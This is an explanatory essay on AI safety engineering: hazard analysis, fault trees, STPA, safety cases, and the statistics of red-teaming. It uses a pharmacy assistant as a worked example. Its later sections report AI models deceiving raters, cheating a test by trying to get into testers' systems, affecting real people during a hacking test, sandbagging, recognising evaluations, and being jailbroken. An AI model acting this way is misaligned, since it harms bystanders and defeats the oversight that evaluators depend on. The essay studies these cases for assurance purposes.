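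In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) adapt failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to AI. Their table lists typical causes, warning signs and controls for twelve failure modes. For example, an AI agent might take an unsafe action because its instructions are ambiguous or it has more permissions than it needs. The controls include narrower permissions, an independent check on each action, and a way to reverse it. A small software firm could use this table as a checklist straight away.

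The scores are harder to fill in. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of a model that learns during training to deceive the people who rate its answers. The paper rates the severity as catastrophic, the likelihood as "low but non-zero" and the chance of detection as extremely low. Those ratings are reasonable, but they don't help a company decide how much to spend on addressing the risk.

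FMEA is also slow and depends heavily on the experts' experience, as Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) note in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*. Because it goes through a system part by part, it can overlook accidents in which no part has obviously failed. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant's search tool retrieves a real but outdated procedure, the language model summarises it correctly and presents it as current, and a technician follows it.

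### Starting from the accident

To build a fault tree, analysts write the unwanted event at the top and work down through everything that could cause it. They join causes with an "or" if any one of them would be enough, and with an "and" if the event happens only when they occur together.

NASA was late to adopt fault trees. According to its *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave such a low probability of mission success that the agency was discouraged from doing more such calculations. NASA relied on FMEA and other methods that don't use probabilities until after it lost the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The American nuclear industry had begun using probabilistic methods after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

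For the pharmacy, the top event could be that a branch hands over a medicine on a cancelled prescription. This happens only if the assistant sends the order and both the ordering software and the branch pharmacist miss the problem. Suppose the assistant sends 10,000 orders a month on cancelled prescriptions, and each of the two checks misses 1 in 100. If the checks fail independently, both miss the same order 1 time in 10,000, so about one patient a month gets medicine on a cancelled prescription.

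But the software and the pharmacist may be reading the same patient record. If the record is out of date, both will approve the order, however careful the pharmacist is. Suppose that a tenth of each check's failures come from this shared cause. The shared cause then defeats both checks 1 time in 1,000. The remaining failures, 0.9% for each check, still coincide only by chance. The probability that both checks fail is about

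0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) = 0.001081

or 1 time in 925. About eleven patients a month now get the wrong medicine instead of one. A third check that read the same record would hardly help, because it would only bring the figure to about 1 in 1,000. The chain would do much better to update the record more often.

Reliability engineers call this calculation the beta-factor model, and IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, suggests using it. The nuclear industry has treated shared causes of failure as a separate subject for decades, and the IAEA published *Procedures for Conducting Common Cause Failure Analysis in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* in 1992.

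Shared causes are a serious problem for AI systems because developers often use one language model to check another. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested pairs of AI agents on 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to the other. When both agents were copies of the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks on which either failed. If two checks that each miss 1 order in 100 overlapped that much, both would miss about 1 order in 106, so the second check would catch almost none of the errors the first missed. Using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced the overlap, but choosing one from a different company did not significantly reduce it further.

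In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three different models list the hazard warnings on official pages about chemicals, then took a majority vote. Over about 90 runs each, the best model made no mistakes, the middle one made 7 and the worst made 30. The vote failed once. Voting therefore protected against choosing a bad model, but it was not clearly better than using the best one. If the software that counts the votes also failed 5% of the time, the vote would lose most of its advantage over the middle model. The test covered only nine chemicals, so the exact rates mean little, but it shows that a developer cannot assume that more checks make a system safer and has to measure how often the checks fail together.

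### Starting from control

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas (2018) set out in *STPA Handbook*, begins with the decisions that are supposed to keep a system safe. It grew out of Leveson's view that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems come from unsafe interactions and inadequate control rather than broken parts.

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a spacecraft that crashed while landing. Its legs vibrated as they unfolded, a sensor registered the vibration as a touchdown, and the computer switched off the thruster while the craft was still in the air. The computer followed its program, but its information about the spacecraft was wrong. In STPA, this information is called the controller's process model. A controller can be a computer, a person or a department.

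*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes the four stages of STPA. Analysts first identify the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which shows who controls what and what information comes back. Next, they look for ways each control action could be unsafe, and finally for the reasons this might happen.

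For the pharmacy assistant, the losses would include a patient's injury or death, the exposure of private medical information, and a breach of pharmacy law. Three hazards could lead to them:

- A branch is about to give a patient a medicine, or an amount of it, that the patient should not take.
- A patient is about to run out of a medicine they need.
- Somebody else can see a patient's medical details.

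Each hazard becomes a constraint when analysts turn it around. A branch must not give patients medicines they should not take, for example.

The chain's managers are at the top of the control structure. They decide what the assistant may do and receive complaints and monthly figures. Below them, the application developer writes the assistant's instructions, maintains the ordering software and receives error logs. The model developer supplies the model and receives very little information about pharmacies. The assistant answers customers and sends refill orders through the ordering software to a branch, where a pharmacist approves or rejects them. Doctors issue and cancel prescriptions, which changes the patient records that the assistant and the pharmacist use.

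Drawing this diagram already exposes some gaps. The assistant may not be notified when a pharmacist rejects an order, and so may keep telling the customer that the medicine is on its way. If a doctor cancels a prescription by telephone, branch staff may know hours before the database is updated.

The analysts then take each control action in turn. "Send refill order" could be unsafe in four ways:

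| What goes wrong | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant does not send a needed order | It tells a customer with epilepsy that the refill is on its way, but sends nothing | The patient runs out and has a seizure |
| The assistant sends an order that it should not | The doctor cancelled the prescription last week | The patient takes a drug that is now dangerous for them |
| The assistant sends the order at the wrong time or in the wrong sequence | It sends the order before the customer has answered a question about new medicines | The branch supplies two drugs that interact badly |
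| The order continues too long or stops too soon | A monthly repeat order continues after the treatment should have ended | The patient keeps taking the drug |

A single refill order is over in an instant, so the last row applies only to repeat orders. Analysts can leave a row empty if it doesn't apply, but they have to consider it first. Someone who only brainstormed about the assistant would probably think of the cancelled prescription but might well miss the refill that the assistant promised and never sent.

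The next step is to identify possible causes. The assistant might order a cancelled medicine because it is using last night's copy of the record, or because the customer asked for "my usual blood pressure tablets" and has two prescriptions that fit. The missing order could occur because the assistant writes its reply to the customer separately from its command to the ordering software, so the reply can arrive even if the command fails. Commands might start failing when the model developer releases a new version, if the new model formats them slightly differently and the ordering software discards them.

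From these causes the analysts derive safety requirements:

- The ordering software must check the branch's live record before each order, including each monthly repeat, and must refuse the order if the prescription has expired or a doctor has cancelled it.
- Branch staff must enter a telephone cancellation before they end the call.
- The assistant may tell a customer that an order is on its way only after the branch has confirmed it. If no confirmation arrives within an hour, the software must alert a pharmacist.
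- If a customer's request fits more than one prescription, the assistant must ask which one they mean.
- The model developer must give notice before it replaces the model, and the application developer must repeat the ordering tests before switching.

Most of these requirements concern the software and people around the model. They also assign work to particular companies, which would help a court or regulator decide who should have done what.

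Developers can turn some requirements into rules that software enforces. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) apply a version of STPA to an AI agent that manages a calendar. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why. Doshi and colleagues propose that separate software inspect each action before the agent carries it out. It would block some actions, require others, allow safe ones, and ask the user about the rest. In the pharmacy, such software could block orders on cancelled prescriptions and ask a pharmacist to confirm every order for a strong painkiller.

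Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a simplified mathematical model of the calendar system. A program searched every sequence of actions up to a set length. Without the rules, it quickly found leaks of private data, and with them it found none. This is much stronger evidence than a few thousand successful conversations, but it applies only to the simplified model and depends on someone having correctly labelled the private information. The approach also works better for orders than for advice. Software can look up whether a prescription has expired, but it can't as easily judge whether a long answer about ibuprofen is safe for the person reading it.

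### The trouble with general-purpose models

The pharmacy assistant has a limited job, but the model inside it can be used for many others, and its developer cannot list every action that customers' products might take. Doshi and colleagues accept that general-purpose agents are hard to secure because nobody can state precise safety requirements for them, and they recommend agents with narrower tasks.

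Mylius answers that many hazards arise in the system around a model, which includes input filters, identity checks, monitoring and emergency procedures. A developer can map these hazards without predicting every question users will ask. This answer works well for a developer's internal use of its own model, because the developer controls the whole system, but only partly for a model that thousands of other companies build into their products. In that case, the developer can analyse the uses it expects and what it tells customers about other uses.

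General-purpose models also lack known failure rates. A valve manufacturer can test thousands of valves and publish how often they fail in a data sheet, but Tunctürk and colleagues point out that no such data sheet exists for an AI agent. The problem is worst for rare disasters. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) considered estimating the probability that an AI company loses control of its own systems. They gave up the idea because there is no agreed way to break such an event into steps, no catastrophic case has yet happened, and tests of what models tend to do are too immature.

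Supporters of STPA reply that it doesn't need probabilities. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) likewise lists precautions that engineers can choose without them, such as fast shutdown devices and compartments that stop damage from spreading. But without probabilities, a list of hazards doesn't show which ones to address first. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately left the ranking of the hazards they found to people with access to a company's internal records. In a negligence case, STPA can therefore show which precautions a developer should have considered, but not which ones were worth their cost under the Hand formula.

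Another difficulty is that models change. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence about an AI system applies only to the exact configuration tested, so engineers should record every change to a model, prompt or tool and retest whatever it affects. Mylius thinks this involves less repetition than it seems to, because analysts can reuse much of an STPA after a change. That is probably true of the diagram, since the pharmacy would still have a chain, a branch and a doctor with a new model. But the analysts would have to reconsider the causes that depend on how the model behaves, which may be the important ones.

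STPA has an advantage with software that learns. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, explain that traditional methods work best when a system's behaviour is predictable and an accident can be traced to a faulty part. An AI model may create a hazard while doing exactly what it was trained to do, and STPA can deal with this because it doesn't assume that something has broken. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether their framework would work for AI far more capable than people.

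General-purpose AI has no established risk-management standard that would settle which method a developer should use, according to Carlucci and colleagues. A standard now in development, IEC 63187, takes a modern approach to risk, but specialists do not expect it to cover the problems of advanced general-purpose AI fully. The AI risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology helps companies organise the work, and a 2026 draft from the same agency sets out four stages for designing and interpreting tests. Under general guidelines from the International Organization for Standardization, companies should identify risks systematically, but they are not required to use any of the methods described here. A plaintiff therefore has little to cite as evidence that a developer ignored an accepted standard for hazard analysis.

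### What recent studies found

Mylius applied STPA to an imaginary AI company that uses an agent of unknown trustworthiness for its own research. Other researchers had already sketched an argument that this arrangement could be safe, and Mylius looked for causes of harm that the sketch had left out. One was that staff might detect a leak of confidential code but delay shutting the agent down because an important project was unfinished. Another was that the security team might lack the authority to overrule the head of research. The sketch was not meant to be complete, and Mylius says other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

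Carlucci and colleagues studied a similar case, an AI coding agent inside a typical leading AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. They used STPA and two related methods, one of which is used to find gaps in an organisation's plans. That method showed that the documents described four important responsibilities, including the authority to pause or restrict a model, without specifying who held them. The documents also named someone who could expand the use of a model early, but nobody with the matching power to reduce it.

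The other method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, examines how ordinary work can gradually make a system less safe. It pointed to two possible problems that tests of the model alone would not reveal. When a company upgrades its model overnight, the monitoring may still be tuned to the old one. Reviewers who read the agent's explanation together with its code may also check whether the code matches the explanation instead of whether the code is safe. Carlucci and colleagues had no access to a real company's records, so they could not confirm that these problems occur. They also note that the method assumes people and systems are doing their best, which would be wrong if an agent were deliberately trying to evade its monitors.

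There is a similar result in medicine. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* lists two opposite hazards: a clinician may rely too heavily on an AI system or be too reluctant to use it. Testing the system's accuracy would not reveal either hazard. The pharmacist who approves refill orders could easily start to rely too heavily on the system after seeing several hundred correct orders in a row.

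Companies increasingly use language models to help with hazard analysis, so *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to one such tool. The hazards it identifies include unlogged calls to the model, two documents from different versions of the model without anyone noticing, and a report issued with unresolved errors. A company that relied on such a report in court could have trouble showing how the report was made.

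The best evidence that STPA prevents accidents comes from Google and concerns the reliability of ordinary online services. Mylius reports that two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and that doing the analysis earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is a very good result for less than a year of one person's work, though it is easier to see which defects mattered after the incidents have happened.

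The evidence so far shows that STPA identifies plausible hazards in AI systems that tests of a model would miss. None of these studies compared what two teams found in the same system when one used STPA and the other used a simpler method. The studies are also not fully independent, because Fillingham co-wrote both the Carlucci and the Barrett papers and Mylius advised on both. The people involved may well share some blind spots.

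### Safety cases

A hazard analysis produces a list of dangers and controls. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the controls make a system safe enough for a stated use. Aviation, rail and nuclear operators keep their safety cases up to date for as long as the systems run.

The pharmacy chain might claim that its assistant will cause branches to supply a cancelled medicine no more than once in ten years. It would support this with smaller claims, such as that the ordering software blocks every order on a cancelled prescription, and that doctors' cancellations reach the live record within a minute. Each would need evidence, such as test results or a month of records. A reviewer then looks for defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false or might not follow from the evidence. For example, if branch staff can override the block when they are busy, the claim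 about the software is not enough to support the main claim.

A written argument lets a reader see what the tests are supposed to prove, which is hard to see from test results alone. It also carries a risk of bias, because the people who write it usually want it to succeed.

### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. It concluded that the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind argued that a model would need two things to cause such harm. It would have to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans, and it would need situational awareness, which is roughly an understanding of what it is and its circumstances. DeepMind then used tests to argue that the model did not have both.

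*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six outside reviewers, who each worked about one day a week for three months. They used a method called Assurance 2.0, in which reviewers examine every step of an argument and try to remove any credible doubt that could change its conclusion. Bloomfield helped develop the method, so the review was not a neutral test of whether it works.

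The reviewers thought the argument was clearly presented and the tests were thoughtful, and they commended DeepMind for making the tests public. The case laid out its structure and some of its weaknesses more openly than most public justifications for releasing an AI model. Its main claim also didn't require proving that the model had the right goals, which is a harder problem.

But the case did not define "severe harm". In another paper, DeepMind had said that society should decide where the threshold lies. The reviewers replied that, until society does, the company has to say what its own argument covers. They took "severe harm" to mean a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They also could not tell whether the case covered only the model or also the tools connected to it, or whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind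 or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees.

DeepMind had described three ways a model could do harm, by sabotaging code, research or decisions. The reviewers considered this a useful start, but DeepMind had not published a hazard log, which would list each hazard with its causes, consequences and severity. It had also set no target for how low the risk should be, and without one nobody can say how much evidence is enough.

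The reviewers' most effective criticism concerns DeepMind's claim that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. DeepMind had reasoned that people under normal workplace oversight cannot cause such harm unless they are extremely good at hiding their actions. The reviewers offered two counter-examples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the British economy alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

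In each case, nobody was hiding anything, but one bad change got past the normal checks and reached a system where it could do enormous damage. CrowdStrike's loss is large enough to count as severe harm under the reviewers' own definition, but Knight Capital's is too small. A harmful change that gets through by accident could also get through on purpose, so it seems a weak defence for DeepMind to reply that its case was about deliberate harm and these were both accidents.

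The reviewers thought the test results moderately supported the claim that the model performed poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack the same abilities in real use.

The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind. The company clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, so it may have a hazard log that they never saw. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it only as research. The reviewers judged it by the standard for a release decision, which would be rather harsh for a research paper. They say the gaps reflect the state of the whole field, not just DeepMind.

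Even so, a court or regulator would run into the same problems with any safety case that left out its hazards and its definition of harm. Time would also be a problem, because the review took three months and DeepMind expected its argument to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months.

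## What can red-teaming prove, and what can it not?

The pharmacy chain's safety case needs evidence that the assistant does not give adult doses for children or send orders on cancelled prescriptions, and some of that evidence would come from red-teaming. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using red teams to test the security of classified systems, and AI companies later borrowed the practice from computer security.

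### How an exercise runs

A red team starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, what they want and what resources they have. For the pharmacy, one threat model might describe the customer who wants an early painkiller refill and has an ordinary account and a few free hours. Another might describe the hurried parent, who means no harm. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the team should also define precisely what counts as a successful attack. Otherwise two graders may disagree about whether a vague answer on doses was a failure.

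What red-teaming finds depends on who does the testing. A security specialist would probably attack the ordering software, while a pharmacist would notice that a fluent answer about blood thinners is dangerous. Only someone who reads Spanish would catch the assistant telling a customer to take *once* (eleven) tablets. Majumdar and colleagues report that most testing is still in English and that most company red-teamers know little about linguistics, law or ethics.

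Testers also need access. Some get only the public chat window. Others can read the assistant's instructions and the order logs, which show whether a bad order reached a branch. "White-box" access also lets testers examine the model's inner workings.

A human tester tries an attack, reads the answer and adapts. Automated red-teaming does the same with software. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes the usual setup, in which one model writes the attacks, the target system answers them, and a third model judges the answers. Older models often make better attackers because newer ones tend to refuse to write attacks, but the judge should be as capable as possible. Automation can try thousands of variations overnight, though people still have to decide which hazards are worth testing for.

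Grading errors can distort the failure rate that red-teaming measures. Suppose the pharmacy assistant gives 10,000 answers, of which 10 are dangerous. An automated judge catches 9 of the 10 but also wrongly flags 1% of the good answers, or about 100. It reports 109 failures, about eleven times the true number. A pharmacist has to read all 109 to find the 9 real ones, and this review won't find the dangerous answer that the judge missed.

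Engineers then repair the faults and the testers try again. If the developer fixes a fault by telling the assistant to ask for a child's age, the testers should repeat the original attempt, try variations on it, and ask some ordinary questions to check whether the assistant now refuses too much. Majumdar and colleagues call red-teaming without this cycle of repair and checking "merely a performative exercise".

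### What a model can do, and whether its safeguards hold

A capability test measures what a model could do without its safeguards, so testers usually switch them off. A safeguard test checks whether refusals, filters and other protections stop someone trying to get past them. For the pharmacy chain, a capability test might check whether the model can identify lethal combinations of medicines. It almost certainly can, so the chain would then need to test whether the assistant can withhold that information from a customer in distress.

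Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows why both tests matter. These are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The safety of Fable 5.1, the version for general use, therefore depends heavily on its safeguards. On cyberattacks, Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak", a very serious way around the safeguards. This finding is reassuring, but it does not show how often the safeguards fail.

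A model's safeguards would matter less if testers could show that it was unable to do something dangerous, but this is becoming difficult to show for the strongest models. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5 and still could not set an upper limit on the model's capabilities. Some models also cheat on tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, once ran a hacking test that was impossible to solve because of a configuration error. According to AISI, the model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to get into the testers' systems.

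Capability tests can cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The safeguards were off, and AISI had deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its hacking tests. A law requiring such tests would also have to require testers to contain them.

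### What 3,000 clean conversations show

Suppose the application developer picks 3,000 real conversations at random, puts the customers' questions to a new version of the assistant, and has pharmacists grade the answers. They find nothing dangerous. If the assistant's true failure rate is *p*, the probability of a completely clean result is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰

This equals 5% when *p* is about 0.001. An assistant that failed once in 1,000 conversations would pass the whole test about one time in twenty, and a worse one would pass less often. Passing the test therefore gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 1,000. The "rule of three" approximates this bound by dividing 3 by the number of tests when none of them fail.

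A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 10,000 dangerous answers across the assistant's 10 million monthly conversations. The true number could be zero, but the test can't show that. To lower the bound to ten dangerous answers a month, the pharmacists would need to grade about 3 million conversations and find no dangerous answers. At two minutes each, that would take one pharmacist roughly 55 years of full-time work.

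Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examines the same problem in published safety tests. Eight widely used sets each contain between 250 and 2,100 questions. By the 5% standard, 299 clean answers rule out a failure rate of 1%, but ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes almost 30,000. A test with no failures can therefore be good evidence against a common fault but nearly worthless as evidence against a rare one.

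Kaur also shows how the amount of testing should depend on what is at stake. Suppose a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts with no idea which it has. To distinguish a model that fails 1% of the time from one that fails half as often, the regulator would need 915 tests in a row without a failure. If the unsafe model failed only once in 10,000 times, and the safe one still half as often, the regulator would need about 92,000. As with the Hand formula, a larger possible loss justifies more precaution, but at some point the necessary tests become impossible to run. Kaur concludes that developers will need other kinds of evidence for the rarest harms.

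These figures depend on the tests being independent. If the developer had instead produced the 3,000 tests by writing 25 variations of each of 120 questions, an assistant that answered one variation well would probably answer the others well too. With even a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, the 3,000 tests count as about 880 independent ones under Kaur's method, and the upper bound rises to roughly 1 in 300.

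### Why red-team attempts are different

Red-teamers sensibly look for the conversations most likely to go wrong, so their results don't measure how often things go wrong for customers. If 10 of 200 attempts to get an early painkiller refill succeed, that doesn't mean 5% of customers will get one, because most customers never try. And if all 200 attempts fail, that is very little evidence of how the system will answer a customer who mixes Spanish and English in a question about her heart tablets.

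Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test questions with 9,089 questions that people had asked chatbots. By two measures of similarity, the test questions resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real ones. The real questions came from ordinary use, so the test sets may still resemble real attacks. But without some reason to think that tests resemble actual use, a test that finds no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use.

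Attempts are also easy to miscount. Kaur considers a hundred attempts by one expert to be a single trial if each attempt is based on the answer to the last. A second trial would need someone to start from scratch, preferably a different tester who hasn't seen the first one's notes.

None of this weakens the evidence when testers find a fault. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this use of red-teaming as a kind of "existence proof". One transcript of the assistant ordering a cancelled medicine proves that this can happen, if the transcript is genuine and the grader has read it correctly, but it doesn't show how often. Like an entry in a hazard analysis, the transcript would also be evidence that the company could foresee the next such order.

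A clean result from a red team can still be useful evidence if the company knows how good the team is at finding faults. Kaur suggests trying the same procedure on a model that is known to have the problem. The pharmacy could secretly plant a dosing fault in a copy of the assistant and give it to several red teams. Suppose 90% of the teams get a dangerous dose from the faulty copy, and 10% get one from an acceptable version. A clean result is then nine times as likely from the acceptable version as from the faulty one. If 85% of the teams also get a dangerous dose from the acceptable version, a clean result is only one and a half times as likely, so it is weak evidence that the assistant is acceptable. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build models with known problems but almost never publish how often their testers succeed against them.

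### How much results depend on the method

Chouldechova and colleagues found an example of how a testing method can determine the result. An earlier study had compared two ways of getting round a model's safeguards and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The method with the higher rate had 392 attempts at each harmful request, while the other had one. A request that succeeds 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time, so the comparison couldn't show which method was better.

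Some of the supposedly harmful requests in such studies are not harmful either. One set included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. It also had ten requests in a category on political activity, and Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case.

Srivastava and colleagues describe research in which attackers who adapted to a system's defences got past them more than 90% of the time, although the same defences had almost no reported failures against fixed lists of attacks. The review also cites work showing that changes in the style of an answer, along with deliberate manipulation, could increase an automated judge's miss rate for harmful answers by up to 24 percentage points. These studies compare methods and judges rather than people, but human teams also choose how long to persist and what to count as a failure, so two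 competent teams could easily reach opposite conclusions about the pharmacy assistant.

A reader could allow for some of this if companies reported their methods fully. Kaur examined nine public documents about leading models and found only one result that gave both the exact number of failures and the exact number of tests. Even precise numbers can mislead. The card for Anthropic's older Claude 2 model reported 4 bad results from 328 prompts, which looks like a failure rate of 1.2%. But testers had collected five answers to each prompt, and the card doesn't give the share of the 1,640 answers that were bad, which is the rate users would want to know.

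### Is it security theatre?

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) found no consensus on what AI red-teaming should cover, how to organise it or how to judge the results. It argued that using red-teaming as a catch-all answer to regulators' worries "verges on security theater", meaning measures that appear to protect people but don't. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) similarly argued that companies invoke red-teaming to show that they are already dealing with public concerns.

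Later reviews have not found a settled method for AI red-teaming. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) says that the practice lacks a coherent theoretical foundation. Majumdar and colleagues also report no consensus, but they cite the 2024 paper for this, so theirs is not independent evidence. Srivastava and colleagues rely on a Software Engineering Institute report that reviewed the literature on both AI and computer security. The report found that AI red-teaming was fragmented and lacked standard methods, while computer security had mature procedures for planning attacks and reporting results.

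The critics are right that the public learns almost nothing from the statement "We red-teamed the model", and a developer could satisfy a law that required only red-teaming by asking the model a few mild questions. But narrower, repeatable tests do find real faults. AISI's red-teamers have looked for "universal jailbreaks", general ways around a model's safety rules, in successive generations of models. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says that they found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. The time they needed rose about 40-fold between generations, from minutes to several hours.

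This result is useful although it gives no failure rate. It shows that the safeguards have improved, but that a determined person may still get past them with a day's work. The pharmacy could similarly record how long skilled testers need to obtain an early painkiller refill from each version of the assistant.

### Models that recognise a test

A test is less informative if the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. According to O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*, a model might deliberately do badly on a capability test (sandbagging), or it might appear safer and more cooperative than it is.

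AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports on pre-release tests of AI models. In 96% of cases, the tested version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model follows its intended goals. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its thoughts, according to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

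A model can suspect a test and carry on as normal, so the 96% figure does not mean that Mythos 5.2 behaved better than usual in 96% of cases. Anthropic's own audits come closer to measuring how suspicion affects behaviour. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal state linked its awareness of a test to a choice it made, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

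Running more tests may not help. If the model shows some suspicion that it is being tested in 96% of 1,000 clean runs, only about 40 runs remain, and 40 clean runs give an upper bound of about 7% on the failure rate. Those 40 may not be typical, and the model might have had suspicions that it didn't write down. Kaur makes the related point that if a model settles on one way of behaving whenever it detects a test, every result reflects that one decision, however many tests there are.

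Bad behaviour in a test is still informative. After the AISI incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated versions of the same test for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks the situation is a simulation. A developer therefore shouldn't be able to dismiss a bad result by arguing that the model knew it was a test.

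A model's awareness that it is being tested probably matters less for a dosing error than for deliberate sabotage. An assistant that can't tell a toddler's dose from an adult's will usually get it wrong whether or not it suspects a test. Test awareness matters much more in studies like *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, in which Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed models in a simulated AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. A legal test can't assume that a model that behaves well under examination will continue to do so afterwards. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside testers now need white-box access to look for test awareness that a model never puts into words.

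### What a legal duty would have to specify

A law that only required developers to red-team their systems would let them decide nearly everything that determines the result. The law would also have to specify which harms the tests must cover, and whether they apply to the model alone or to the finished product. For the pharmacy, the tests should cover the ordering software and the languages that customers use. Kaur wants companies to register the harms, the sampling method and the decision criteria before testing starts, and then publish the number of tests, the number of failures and the resulting upper bound. This would stop a company from changing its definition of success unnoticed after poor results.

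The law would also have to define independence. METR tested Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, which removes one conflict of interest. But METR (2026) says Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. That may be a reasonable way to protect confidential details, but a regulator might also want to see the draft. A tester also has a narrower job than an independent auditor, who would check whether the company followed its whole safety process.

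The same evaluation shows how access and time can limit testers. METR had ten business days with the model and could see its written reasoning. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Ten days may be enough to repeat a standard set of tests, but it leaves little time to follow up a strange result. By comparison, the outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case took three months to examine a single argument.

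Testers need to finish early enough for the company to act on their findings, but late enough that the version they test is close to the final product. METR (2026) dates its observations on Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, about seven weeks before it published them, and says a later report calls the version it tested "Model 3 Early". A law could require testers to repeat the important tests if the model changes substantially after they finish.

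Finally, someone has to act on the findings. The law could require the developer to record each serious fault, repair it and have the testers check the repair, or have a named executive explain in writing why the release should go ahead anyway. The findings should also reach other companies that use the same model. Majumdar and colleagues propose coordination centres that would pass reports about a particular model or type of harm to whoever has subscribed to them. Publishing every detail immediately would help attackers, so a regulator might receive the full report first, while the public receives a summary.

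### Protecting people who test in good faith

Outside researchers may find faults that no company has paid anyone to look for. A doctor who suspects that a pharmacy's AI assistant gives bad advice in Tagalog might want to test it with several hundred questions. This could break the service's terms of use, and some kinds of testing could break laws against computer misuse, so the doctor might reasonably decide not to run the test.

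Majumdar and colleagues recommend standard forms for reporting faults and a "safe harbor", which would protect testers from legal consequences if they follow agreed rules in good faith. The case for a safe harbor is strong because the threat of a lawsuit mainly discourages people who would have reported the problem. Someone who wants to use a system to steal painkillers is unlikely to worry about its terms of use.

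A thief could claim to be a researcher after being caught, and honest testers can also do damage, as AISI's experience shows. A test order that went through at the pharmacy could use up medicine that a real patient needed. The protection should therefore depend on conduct that a court can check. Researchers might have to stay out of other people's records, stop once they have demonstrated a fault, report it promptly and give the company a fixed time to repair it before they publish. The chain could make this much easier by giving them a copy of the assistant with fictional patients and a fictional branch.

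## What does continuous monitoring have to catch, and how fast?

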